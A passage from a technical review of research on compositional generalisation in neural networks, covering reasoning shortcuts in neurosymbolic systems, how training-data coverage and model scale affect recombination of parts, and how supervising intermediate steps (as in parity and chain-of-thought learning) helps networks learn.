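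Researchers can sometimes count the shortcuts in advance. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider a network that must learn to label images of the digits 0 to 3. The only rules are that its labels for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must its labels for 1 and 2. Of the 24 ways to give each digit a different label, 8 satisfy these rules, and the 7 wrong ones are shortcuts. Giving the network the correct label for the 1 leaves two possibilities, and adding the correct label for either the 0 or the 3 leaves only the right one.

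Takemura and colleagues then searched eight benchmark tasks for shortcuts and found some in each. When they required each symbol to have exactly one meaning, the shortcuts disappeared from two tasks. In two driving tasks, the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. These counts may be too high, because the researchers used small sets of rules and examples, and the full training data might rule out some of the shortcuts.

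By the same reasoning, Sudoku's rules can teach a network little about the digits. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a correct grid gives another correct grid, so the rule that digits must differ allows all 362,880 ways of naming nine digits. In Shahid and Rothe's study, the correct solutions would determine the names of the digits that occur in training, but the rule does not distinguish between the 120 possible ways to name the five unseen digits. KenKen's arithmetic would distinguish many of them, since a 3 and a 7 contribute different amounts to a sum. A test that combined unseen digits with arithmetic would therefore reveal more about whether the network has learned what its symbols mean.

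Shortcuts also limit how well a logical penalty can train a network to reason. A model can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false, and *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) identifies this as a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal.

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether shortcuts arise depends on the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the loss. The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols, but this can be expensive. Another is to train on several tasks that use the same symbols under different rules, so that a wrong meaning that works for one task fails on another. In the driving example, the wrong meaning would fail if the network were also trained on the ambulance's rules.

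### Neuro-symbolic claims in late 2026

Neuro-symbolic researchers themselves make fairly modest claims about generalisation. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, written after an October 2026 workshop organised by CNRS, the French national research agency, call it a hypothesis that explicit rules and reusable components help systems handle unfamiliar combinations. They cite encouraging results on sorting, on adding longer numbers than those in training, and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks. These tests all use larger versions of a familiar task, so they provide more evidence about handling greater length than about handling new combinations of familiar parts.

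Marra and colleagues also give a small example of a shortcut. A network is given three images of digits and trained only to make its first two readings add up to the third. It can do this every time by reading every image as 0. They conclude that a guarantee about such a system is useful only to the extent that its symbols match what people mean by them.

They argue that the symbolic part of a system need not be differentiable, contrary to common belief. Gradients only have to reach the neural network, and there are several ways to obtain them from a solver that gives exact answers. This weakens one reason for building the iLTN, since Shahid and Rothe criticise earlier systems for using reasoners without gradients, which they say can hinder training.

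Learning to recognise symbols may be enough if the system uses an exact solver. A network that reads every clue correctly and passes the clues to an ordinary Sudoku program will solve both easy and hard puzzles without having learned to reason. The program's designer supplied the reasoning, which works as long as the rules are right. The system is then limited by how well the network recognises symbols. At 95% accuracy per digit, with independent errors, a network would read all the clues of a 30-clue Sudoku correctly only about 21% of the time.

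## Can more data and larger models do the job without a reasoning objective?

On some tasks, ordinary networks learn to recombine parts without any training signal aimed at reasoning. The most direct evidence is in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), where plain networks trained only on prediction error solved new combinations once they were large enough and had trained on enough different combinations. Other studies suggest that the variety of combinations matters much more than the number of examples, and that tasks with several dependent steps are harder to learn this way.

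### Tasks built from modules

Each task in the main experiment is itself a small network that the learner must imitate. The researchers start with a pool of M modules, each a table of random weights. To create a task, they pick up to K modules, multiply each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and add the results. The correct output for an input x is then

y = Ω · ReLU((Σ z_k Θ_k) x),

where the Θ_k are the chosen modules, the z_k are their strengths, and Ω is a last set of weights that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The modules are the parts, and each choice of modules is a combination.

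The learner is a multilayer perceptron, a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. It has no attention, no loop and no component designed to combine things. It receives x and a description of the task, predicts y in one pass, and is trained to reduce its prediction error. The researchers tested it on tasks held out of training, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

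Scores on the held-out tasks rose as the number of training tasks grew. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, despite their greater capacity to memorise. All the networks were trained with the same objective, so differences in objective cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed. The form of the task description made little difference, as the table shows for tasks with 16 modules and K = 3.

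| Task description | What the network receives | R² on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The list of module strengths | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal | The same list after a fixed random rotation | 1.00 |
| Language | A written instruction naming the modules | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | The list after a reversible network has scrambled it | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | The list with ranges of strengths swapped around | 0.98 |
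| Few-shot | Example inputs and outputs for the task | 0.97 |

The pattern also held in a grid world where an agent had to act on several preferences at once. Accuracy was 92% with the three simplest descriptions, and 82% and 84% with the two scrambled ones. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain networks. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) likewise found that compositional reasoning improved steadily with model size, but analogical reasoning did not. The smallest models almost never learned analogical reasoning, mid-sized ones often did, and it became harder again for the widest ones.

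These results need not conflict with those of *COGITAO*, whose training sets contained very few different combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues counted a network as successful when its R² passed 0.95. The number of training tasks needed to pass that threshold grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Their definition of compositional generalisation requires this, because the number of training tasks must grow less than exponentially with K, the number of modules per task. Experiments with K between four and six are consistent with that requirement, but they cannot establish what happens when K is much larger.

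### Why a rule takes fewer neurons than a list

A network could store each task separately, but the number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules out of 16, 4,960 ways to choose 3 out of 32, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 out of 32. The total for choosing K modules out of M is roughly proportional to M^K.

Redhardt and colleagues proved that a plain network can instead compute the rule, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. Their proof constructs such a network. Its first layer adds up the chosen modules according to their strengths. The next layers must multiply these sums by the input, which ReLU units cannot do directly. But

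xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

so the network only has to calculate squares, and a row of ReLU units can approximate a square with short straight lines. The number of lines depends on the permitted error ε and not on the number of modules. In total, the network needs on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons. Going from 16 modules to 32 therefore at most roughly doubles the size of this solution, while the list of three-module tasks becomes about nine times as long.

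The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't known whether gradient descent is guaranteed to find it. Marty and colleagues' account of simplicity gives some reason for optimism, because the list is much longer than the rule.

The theorem also leaves open how many training examples a network needs. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simplified model of learning. In the model, an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the input gains dimensions, but a network whose modules match the structure of the task doesn't. Like the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld, this model uses fixed features, so networks that learn their own features may do better. Boopathy and colleagues also note that modular networks often fail to use their modules as intended,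 and they had to design a special learning rule to align the modules with the task.

### Which combinations must training contain?

Even when every part occurs in training, the data may not determine how the parts combine. Suppose each answer is the sum of two numbers,

y = a_i + b_j, with a = (1, 2) and b = (10, 20).

The training set contains only the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), with answers 11 and 22. The correct answer for the unseen pair (1, 2) is 1 + 20 = 21. Changing a₁ from 1 to 6 and b₁ from 10 to 5 keeps their sum at 11, so the new values fit the training data equally well, but they predict 6 + 20 = 26 for the unseen pair. More examples of the two trained pairs would never show which values are right.

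Adding the pair (2, 1), whose answer is 12, solves the problem. The altered values would give 2 + 5 = 7 for it, so they no longer fit. The three answers together determine the fourth:

a₁ + b₂ = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) − (a₂ + b₁) = 11 + 22 − 12 = 21.

The original split meets the formal condition that Shahid and Rothe use for a test of composition. Yet even a learner that knows the answers are sums could pass only by luck. The condition ensures that a test is new, but not that the training data contains enough information to pass it.

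Redhardt and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements. Compositional support, a term from Wiedemer and colleagues, means that every module occurs somewhere in training. Connected support means that every group of modules occurs at least once with a module outside the group. In the example, the pair (2, 1) connects two otherwise separate groups. Without connected support, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data, so no learner can be sure of finding the right one.

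Their experiments support this. Networks generalised poorly when training left out one module or split the modules into two groups that never mixed. Having a few modules occur far more often than the others did no harm. But scores fell noticeably when a few modules were so rare that most of them appeared in only one training task, possibly because a network can easily memorise a module that appears so rarely.

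Connected coverage can still be very sparse. If each of the two parts has 100 possible values, there are 10,000 pairs, but 199 well-chosen pairs can connect all the values. The first pair connects two values, and each further pair can add one more. A learner that already adds the parts together needs at least these 199 pairs. A network also has to discover that addition is the rule, so it usually needs many more.

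### Reading the parts from the hidden layers

If a network has learned the parts, they should be detectable in its internal activations. Redhardt and colleagues tested this with a linear decoder, which predicts the strength of each module from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. They fitted the decoder on training tasks and tested it on held-out ones. For tasks described by examples, a linear decoder could not recover the modules from the description itself (R² of −0.23, worse than guessing the average), but it could from the network's third layer (0.90). The network had evidently inferred which modules the examples came from.

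Networks whose parts were more decodable also did better on new combinations. Decodability accounted for at least 94% of the variation in held-out scores within each value of K, and at least 84% within each type of description. Even when networks received the plain list of strengths, which is perfectly decodable by definition, the strengths became harder to recover from the deeper layers of the networks that failed. Liang and colleagues' networks similarly lost their separate coordinates.

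The researchers then applied the method to four image generators, FLUX.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote more than two dozen kinds of prompt, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt", and used another AI model to judge whether each picture matched. When a decoder could recover the requested parts more accurately from a generator's activations, the generator drew the picture correctly more often (R² between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on the generator). This correlation is across kinds of prompt, so it may arise partly because some requests are hard both to represent and to draw. The experiment did not test whether improving the internal representation would fix the pictures.

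### More pictures or more combinations?

Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks. A developer could also collect more examples of the same combinations, which is often easier. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) compared the two approaches using pictures with two properties, such as colour and shape. Each property has *n* possible values, and each value appears in training with *k* values of the other property. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, for example, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations. The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, to name both properties. They made the test as easy as they could, even choosing the version of each network that did best on the unseen combinations.

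When each property had three values and each value was paired with two others in training, the networks recognised nearly everything in the trained combinations but did much worse on the unseen ones. Accuracy at naming handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training. In every dataset at least one property transferred fairly well, with drops as small as 3%.

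Making the training set four times larger barely helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80% lower. However, this experiment used *k* = 1, so each colour always occurred with the same shape. A network could name the colour correctly from the shape alone, however many such pictures it was trained on. The result therefore illustrates the need for connected coverage, but it does not show how much extra examples help when the combinations are connected.

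Accuracy on unseen combinations improved greatly as the training set covered more of the possible combinations. It was at chance when coverage was below about 10%, reached 60 to 80% when coverage was between about 25% and 75%, and passed 90% on most datasets when coverage was above 75%. At high coverage, the internal code for a picture also became close to the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape.

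Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, separated the effect of variety from the effect of volume more cleanly. They trained diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, to draw four shapes in eight colours. They fixed the total number of pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and varied how many of the 32 combinations these covered. Covering more combinations improved accuracy on the held-out ones, even though the models trained on fewer pictures of each. Adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 pictures and 75% coverage, the models drew every held-out combination correctly.

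Sethi and colleagues also varied the numbers of shapes and colours. Accuracy on held-out combinations was around 40% when each shape appeared in training with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. But when models had to combine a shape with a number of objects, they drew the right shape only 10% of the time even at 75% coverage, mostly because the objects touched and merged. The models also struggled with values well outside the training range, such as much larger circles, and training on more combinations of familiar sizes does not provide such values.

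More examples seem to help somewhat when the training data include enough combinations. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on grids of 100 combinations, such as ten colours and ten object counts, and held out up to 80 of them. Accuracy on held-out combinations rose as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 pictures, but at every size it fell as they held out more combinations. Colours transferred best and spatial relations worst. Even with 80 combinations held out, each value still appeared with two partners, which may be why more pictures helped here but hardly helped in the experiment with one partner.

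When a task has more than two parts, it may be enough for training to cover pairs of parts rather than whole combinations. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026), robots trained on only a few tasks did poorly on new ones, although every part had occurred in training. When the training tasks covered the pairs of parts, success levelled off at about 8 training tasks in a family of 16 and about 16 in a family of 64.

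### CLIP and DINO

Models trained on very large collections of pictures might already have learned to separate the parts, even though those collections leave out most combinations. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web, and found that most pairs never do.

They then tested CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. They assumed that each picture's code is the sum of two vectors, one for each of its properties, and estimated these vectors from only two combinations per value. They proved that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest if the assumption holds exactly and the vectors are independent of each other. On every dataset, the best model passed 90% accuracy for at least one property. CLIP was strongest on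 colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No model came close to perfect accuracy on everything. The pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch when the classifiers were more flexible, but still improved as the classifiers trained on more varied combinations.

A follow-up by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, examines whether codes must have this additive form. It considers linear classifiers trained on the codes of a fixed network. The classifiers must label every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever valid set of combinations they were trained on. When each property has two values, this requires the codes to be sums of one vector per property, with changes in different properties at right angles to each other. The requirement of identical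 probabilities is strict, and a network could generalise well in practice without meeting it.

The paper also measures how closely existing models fit this description. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, up to DINOv3, sums of this kind accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in the codes, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models that fit the description better also recognised unseen combinations more accurately. Pretraining on large datasets appears to produce part of the structure needed for composition.

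### Tasks with dependent steps

In Redhardt and colleagues' main experiment, the modules in a task all act at once, so a network can add them up in a single layer, however many there are. Shahid and Rothe's claim concerns steps that depend on one another, where good coverage helps an answer-only network less.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply several functions in a row to a six-letter string. They used six functions, each a random table that replaces every letter with another. They trained the models on a random 80% of the possible sequences of functions and tested them on the other 20%. Models trained only on final answers scored 0% at every length from two to six functions, while those also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect. Pruthi and colleagues trained each model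 until its loss levelled off, so they may have missed the very late generalisation that Wang and colleagues observed.

With more ordinary functions, such as sorting letters or extracting vowels, the answer-only models often did well. Pruthi and colleagues found that different sequences of these functions can be equivalent. For example, the most common letter of a string is the same whether or not the string is sorted first. Accuracy was about 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. Some earlier successes of answer-only training may therefore have come from models recognizing a familiar function in a new form. This doesn't explain the results of Redhardt and colleagues, who require every choice of modules to produce a different function.

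*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) measures how much data a two-step task needs. The network receives three symbols. A first function, hidden from the network, turns the first two into an intermediate result, and a second function combines that result with the third symbol to give the answer. Both functions are random tables, so the network can learn which pairs of symbols are interchangeable only from examples. Similarly, "the issuer of the Royal Proclamation" and "Queen Victoria's paternal grandfather" are interchangeable because both refer to George III, so any further question about them has the same answer. A network can detect this if its training data contains the same further question about both.

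With 50 possible symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to provide at least one such piece of evidence for every test question, so a learner could in principle answer them all. But networks trained on 10,000 examples learned questions with little evidence much more slowly than questions with plenty, and networks became reliable on all questions only with around 20,000 examples.

Chang and colleagues proved that if a learner needs *k* pieces of evidence, the number of examples required grows roughly as the number of symbols to the power 2.5 − 0.5/*k*. In their experiments the power was 2.26, close to the prediction for *k* = 2. Doubling the number of symbols would require nearly five times as many examples, while the number of possible questions would grow eightfold. The power stayed the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models did not reduce the need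 for data. For tasks with three steps, the power was 2.58.

Chang and colleagues' networks succeeded with answer-only training, while those of Pruthi and colleagues scored zero, but the two tests held out different things. In Chang and colleagues' test, a new question is a new set of three symbols. With 20,000 training examples, each pair of second and third symbols appears about eight times on average, with various first symbols. Pruthi and colleagues held out whole sequences of functions, so their networks had never practised those sequences on any input.

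On some tasks, networks fail to generalize even when they train on most of the possible examples. Suppose a customer's country and the product determine which warehouse sends an order, and the price depends on the warehouse, the delivery speed and, again, the country. Two orders from the same warehouse but different countries have different prices, so a network that trains only on prices has little evidence that the warehouse is the same. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity, because one input, here the country, affects the answer along two paths. They trained networks on about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples of such a task, and the networks still failed on many of the rest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did little better. Very long training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network still did not represent each intermediate result in a single, consistent way.

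Training the networks to write out intermediate results reduced the data they needed. For three-step tasks, the power fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required about 3.4 times as many examples instead of six times as many. This training also improved accuracy on the task with two paths, but the networks still did not reach perfect scores under conditions where they had mastered the plain two-step task.

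## What is gained by supervising the steps?

Chang and colleagues found that networks needed fewer examples when trained to write out intermediate results. On some tasks, gradient descent learns quickly with these steps but makes almost no progress without them. The clearest case is determining whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s (its parity).

### Eight bits and a hidden subset

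Suppose we pick the first, third, fourth and sixth positions in strings of eight bits. In the string 10110010, the bits at these positions are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Three of them are 1s, so the parity is odd and the answer is 1. A network trains on random strings with their answers and must then give the answers for new strings, without being told which positions count.

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible subsets, and any two of them give the same answer for exactly half of all strings. A network that uses the first, third and fourth positions but misses the sixth is therefore right half the time, no better than random guessing. Getting closer to the right subset doesn't reduce the error, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

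Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how little information the gradient contains. Write the correct answer h(x) as +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and let ∂p(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. With a squared loss, the average gradient over all strings is

E[p(x) ∂p(x)] − E[h(x) ∂p(x)].

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly the answers correlate with ∂p(x). The 256 possible answer functions are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with ∂p(x) add up to at most G², the average squared size of ∂p(x), and their average is at most G²/256. With 30 bits the limit on the average is about a billionth of G², so the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is the right one. In the researchers' experiment, a network with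 one hidden layer did worse as the strings grew, and no better than chance at about 30 bits. The argument holds for any architecture, so the researchers do not expect a deeper or wider network to help.

Suppose the training data also contains the running parities of the chosen bits, which in the example are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first is a copy of one bit, and each of the others combines the previous parity with one more bit. At every step the network has to find one position among eight, so the limit on the signal rises from G²/256 to G²/8. The difference grows quickly with length. If the parity depends on 16 of 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible subsets, but each step still has only 32 candidate positions.

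Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that steps make the task learnable. Their steps combine bits in pairs rather than keeping a running total. For example, the steps can be the parity of the first and third bits, the parity of the fourth and sixth, and then the parity of those two results. With a loss on every step, a simple recurrent network can reach any desired accuracy in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without the steps, it stays close to chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. They also trained an ordinary transformer on strings of 32 bits. It learned the task easily with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) gives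 a similar proof for a transformer.

The result also holds beyond parity. A circuit of simple logic gates can represent any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, and a network can learn any such function efficiently if its training data includes the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone.

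### What the parity proofs assume

The answers do contain enough information to identify the subset. Each string and its answer form an equation about which positions count, and eight independent equations are enough to solve for all eight positions. The obstacle is gradient descent, but the proof covers only methods that receive the average gradient with a small error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that this does not rule out learning the parity with stochastic gradient descent, which uses the gradients of individual examples, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from those. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result applies only to full gradient descent.

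The difficulty also depends on the subset being random and unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn parity from the answers alone if every bit counts. Steps still seem to help in that case, since *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee with them than without.

Whoever writes the steps must already know the subset. Any two consecutive running parities reveal the value of the next chosen bit, so the steps largely give the network the procedure it is supposed to discover. The number of steps grows with the length of the string, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number would be enough. The test strings also come from the same distribution as the training strings, so the proofs show that steps can make a task learnable, but not that a network trained on steps recombines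 its skills in new ways.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which the intermediate labels described images. A network received one or more images, each of a sloping line, and had to say whether the number of upward-sloping lines was odd or even. With a loss on the answer alone, it succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 updates. With an additional loss on the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 updates. The additional loss scored only whether the network read each image correctly, which makes it a grounding objective, and the comparison by Shahid and Rothe lacked one.

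### How many examples does a trace save?

Besides a stronger gradient, steps provide more information per example. Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate how much this information helps, using a framework from *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025). In this framework, a single function takes the text so far and outputs the next token. Applying it T times produces a reasoning trace whose last token is the answer. The learner knows that the function belongs to a certain class and must find it from complete traces or from final answers alone. The size of the class is measured by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

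Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d × T when the learner sees only answers, and in proportion to d × log T when it sees traces. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the log T, so the number needed with traces doesn't depend on their length. If d is 10, T is 100 and the acceptable error rate is 5%, the learner needs roughly 20,000 examples with answers alone and 200 with traces, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is the most that traces can save. Hanneke and colleagues also showed that, with answers alone, almost any growth rate in T between constant and linear occurs for some class of functions. Where the rate is constant, a long trace saves little.

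Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that learning to reproduce whole traces takes no more examples than learning a single step, up to a constant factor, even though one wrong token makes the whole trace wrong. Li's method is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for every new question. In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for yes-or-no tokens with a simple method, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. The models tend to make mistakes at different steps, so the majority can be right at every step even if no single model is. For traces of 1,000 tokens and 95% confidence, 16 models are enough.

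These guarantees assume flawless traces, test questions from the training distribution, and the same function at every step. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step used a different function, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T even with traces.

How much a trace reduces the number of examples needed also depends on what its steps contain. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how often a wrong rule would produce exactly the same trace and answer as the right one. Suppose each wrong rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs. If the steps merely repeat the answer, a wrong rule matches the right one on 99% of inputs, and each example provides −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 units of information. If every wrong rule instead writes a step that differs from the right rule's on half of the inputs, each example provides −ln 0.5, or about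 0.69 units, and the learner needs about 70 times fewer examples.

For parity, though, the difference is in computation, not a lack of information. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for a finite class, such as the 256 subsets, is the same with and without traces. But if it is easy to find a function that fits given next tokens, learning from traces is easy too, while learning from answers may not be.

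### A signal for each step, or more room to compute?

Models that write steps may also do better because they get extra computation. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer cannot recognise parity in one pass but can if it writes steps. This limit must concern strings of unlimited length, because a large enough network can handle any fixed length in one pass. For strings of moderate length, researchers can separate the benefit of extra computation from that of supervision by training a network on steps and then removing them.

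In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers to read 15 to 25 numbers and give their sum modulo *n*, the remainder after division by *n*. The networks failed when trained on the final result alone but succeeded when trained on every intermediate sum. A third group started with all the intermediate sums, which the researchers then removed from the training sequences one after another until the network gave the result immediately. Many of these runs got over 95% of new sequences right. These networks had the same architecture as those trained on results alone and did the same amount of computation before answering, but they had seen the steps in training. This is good evidence that supervising the steps is valuable in itself.

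But the networks became less robust without the written steps. Networks that still wrote the intermediate sums did almost as well on sequences whose total the researchers had biased towards certain values as on ordinary sequences. Networks that answered immediately were much less likely to do so. In two runs the paper shows in detail, accuracy on the biased sequences fell progressively as the steps disappeared. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect this is because a network without the steps has to add more than two numbers at once, which is hard to learn robustly from uniformly random sequences.

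The networks don't seem to carry out the old steps one layer at a time. Some succeeded with a single layer, and with the same number of parameters, wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones. Counting modulo 11 or 13 was harder than counting modulo 14, 15 or 16. The researchers tentatively attribute this to 11 and 13 being prime. A network can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 in parallel and combining the results, but a prime can't be split this way.

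Two papers prove that a network can learn parity by this route. In Tsilivis and colleagues' proof, a simplified one-layer transformer first learns the running parities, which are then removed one by one until it gives the right answer for every possible string in one pass. Its design includes a unit that turns any sum into its parity, so it only has to learn which bits to add. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, use the tree of pairs and a transformer with several layers. If the parity depends on eight bits, the tree has seven results. Training begins with all seven, then blanks out the four at the bottom, and then the next two, so that only the answer remains. This design also builds in much of the structure, because each result can draw only on lower levels of the tree. The blanks stay in the sequence as padding, which gives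 the network extra positions where it can compute in parallel.

Removing the steps gradually may not be essential. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers on a mixture of traces of every length, each with a hint about how long the answer should be. The same network could then answer immediately or write out all the steps.

### Explanations as an extra target

Training can also score whether a network identifies the reason for an answer, without requiring it to write anything first. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested this on puzzles modelled on a well-known IQ test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network chooses the missing picture from eight candidates. The pictures follow rules that each apply a relation to one attribute of the shapes or lines. For example, the shapes may get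 steadily darker along each row. The researchers trained their best network once to predict only the answer and once to predict both the answer and a string of 12 bits that marks which relations, objects and attributes the puzzle's rules involve.

| Test puzzles | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Familiar rules in new pairs | 41.9% | 56.3% |
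| Rules on familiar attributes in new pairs | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| New rules made of familiar relations and attributes | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes, absent from training | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Sizes and colours outside the training range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Random guessing would score 12.5%. The explanations helped considerably when the test paired familiar rules in new ways. They hardly helped when the network had to build a rule from a relation and an attribute that it had seen only in other rules, although this is also a new combination of familiar parts.

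The comparison is unusually clean because only the extra target and the labels it requires changed, while the architecture, the puzzles and the computation before the answer stayed the same. But the explanations also helped on puzzles like those in training. In the test with new pairs of attributes, accuracy on the familiar pairs rose from 46.7% to 73.4%, while the gap between familiar and new pairs stayed at about 20 percentage points. The network mostly became better at the puzzles in general, which also improved its accuracy on new combinations.

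### Learning the steps without seeing them

Other experiments suggest that a network with room to compute can do without correct steps. In neural algorithmic reasoning, networks learn to imitate classic algorithms such as sorting or finding the shortest path, and researchers test them on inputs several times larger than those in training. Standard training also teaches networks to predict "hints", the algorithm's intermediate states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, left the hints out. They changed the architecture and added an objective that regularises the network's intermediate computations without using the algorithm's steps. Their networks were competitive with those trained on hints, and considerably better at sorting. This is evidence that step supervision is unnecessary, but it does not show that training on answers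 alone is enough, because the added objective still acts on the intermediate computations. The experiments also tested larger inputs rather than new combinations.

Small recursive puzzle solvers are closer to Shahid and Rothe's iterative network, with a similar loss on every revision of the solution. *Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes one with only 7 million parameters that solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus. The earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million, solved 55%. Much of this improvement came from sending the gradient back through each whole round of revision. When she sent it back through only the last step of each round, accuracy dropped to about 57%.

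The paper also cites an analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmark. Scoring a series of revisions instead of only one doubled accuracy on ARC puzzles from 19% to 39%, while the model's hierarchy added only about three percentage points. Repeated scoring therefore mattered more than the hierarchy, but each scored revision also adds a round of computation, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scoring itself. These solvers also learn to improve a guess without being shown correct intermediate steps.

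### Training on composition itself

In metalearning, the choice of problems pushes the network to compose. The logic resembles a test that Russin and colleagues credit to the philosopher Gareth Evans. In a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences, a speaker who understands all 100 may know the meaning of each of the 20 words or may have memorised 100 separate sentence meanings. We cannot tell which from those sentences alone. Evans proposed teaching the speaker a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker then understands it in others.

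Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, turned a test of this kind into a training method. Each training episode assigns new meanings to a small set of invented words. A few study examples might show that "dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one, and "fep" for doing the preceding thing three times. The network then has to interpret new combinations such as "wif fep". The loss depends only on the network's answers.

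The researchers gave 25 people a similar task, with 14 study examples and 10 new instructions. People followed the rules exactly in about 81% of their answers, and the network did so in about 82%. The network also made similar mistakes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because its training answers had included typical human errors. A network trained this way on SCAN got over 99% of the new "jump" commands right, while ordinary networks get almost all of them wrong. But networks trained this way got none of the longer SCAN sequences right, and none of the COGS sentences with new structures.

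Woydt, Willig and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that this does not meet the challenge of 1988. They say that such systems succeed only under a narrow definition of the metalearning task, if at all, and that no network has yet learned to combine parts as systematically as people do. The complete failure on longer outputs supports them, since a learner that had the rules would still be able to apply them when the answer got longer. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also make more mistakes on long inputs, though their accuracy rarely drops to zero at once. On the narrower problem of using a new word correctly in familiar patterns, the experiment is strong evidence that a network can learn to compose without a training loss on its intermediate steps, provided it gets a great many training problems that can be solved only by composing.

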